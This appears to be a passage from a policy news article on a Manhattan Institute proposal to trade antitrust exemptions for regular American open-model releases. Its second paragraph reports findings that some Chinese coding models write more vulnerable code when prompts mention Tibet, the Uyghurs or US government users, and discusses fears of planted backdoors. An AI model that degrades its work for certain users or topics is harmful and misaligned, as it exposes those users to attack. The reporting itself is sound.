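Another way to reduce dependence on Chinese models is to publish more American ones. The Manhattan Institute proposes to encourage this by giving American companies an antitrust exemption in exchange for regular releases. It argues that these companies publish capable open models too irregularly for anyone to plan around them, and that they keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Licensing also favours the Chinese models. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of Chinese models have one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American models.

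Much of the institute's case is about the safety of people who use these models. In 2025 CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The institute says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model, but it doesn't want users of critical systems to have to prove that a model is safe.

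Good American alternatives would help those users, since a company can switch suppliers to avoid flawed code. Switching would not protect the company's customers from attackers, who could still choose whichever model worked best. The alternatives might also give attackers a better model.

The trade also requires models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so advanced that they give away a company's most valuable work. The institute believes such models exist but admits the range is narrow. The risk of hacking may narrow it further, because customers mostly want models that are good at programming, and Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping its coding ability had only a modest effect.

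Comparing each release with existing Chinese models would make the tests easier to pass, since an American model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would add little to what is already available. But regular releases judged this way would also regularly raise the baseline for later models. A fixed safety standard would avoid this, but developers would lose the predictability they want. If a laboratory's model failed, Congress would have to decide whether the laboratory could keep its exemption without releasing anything.
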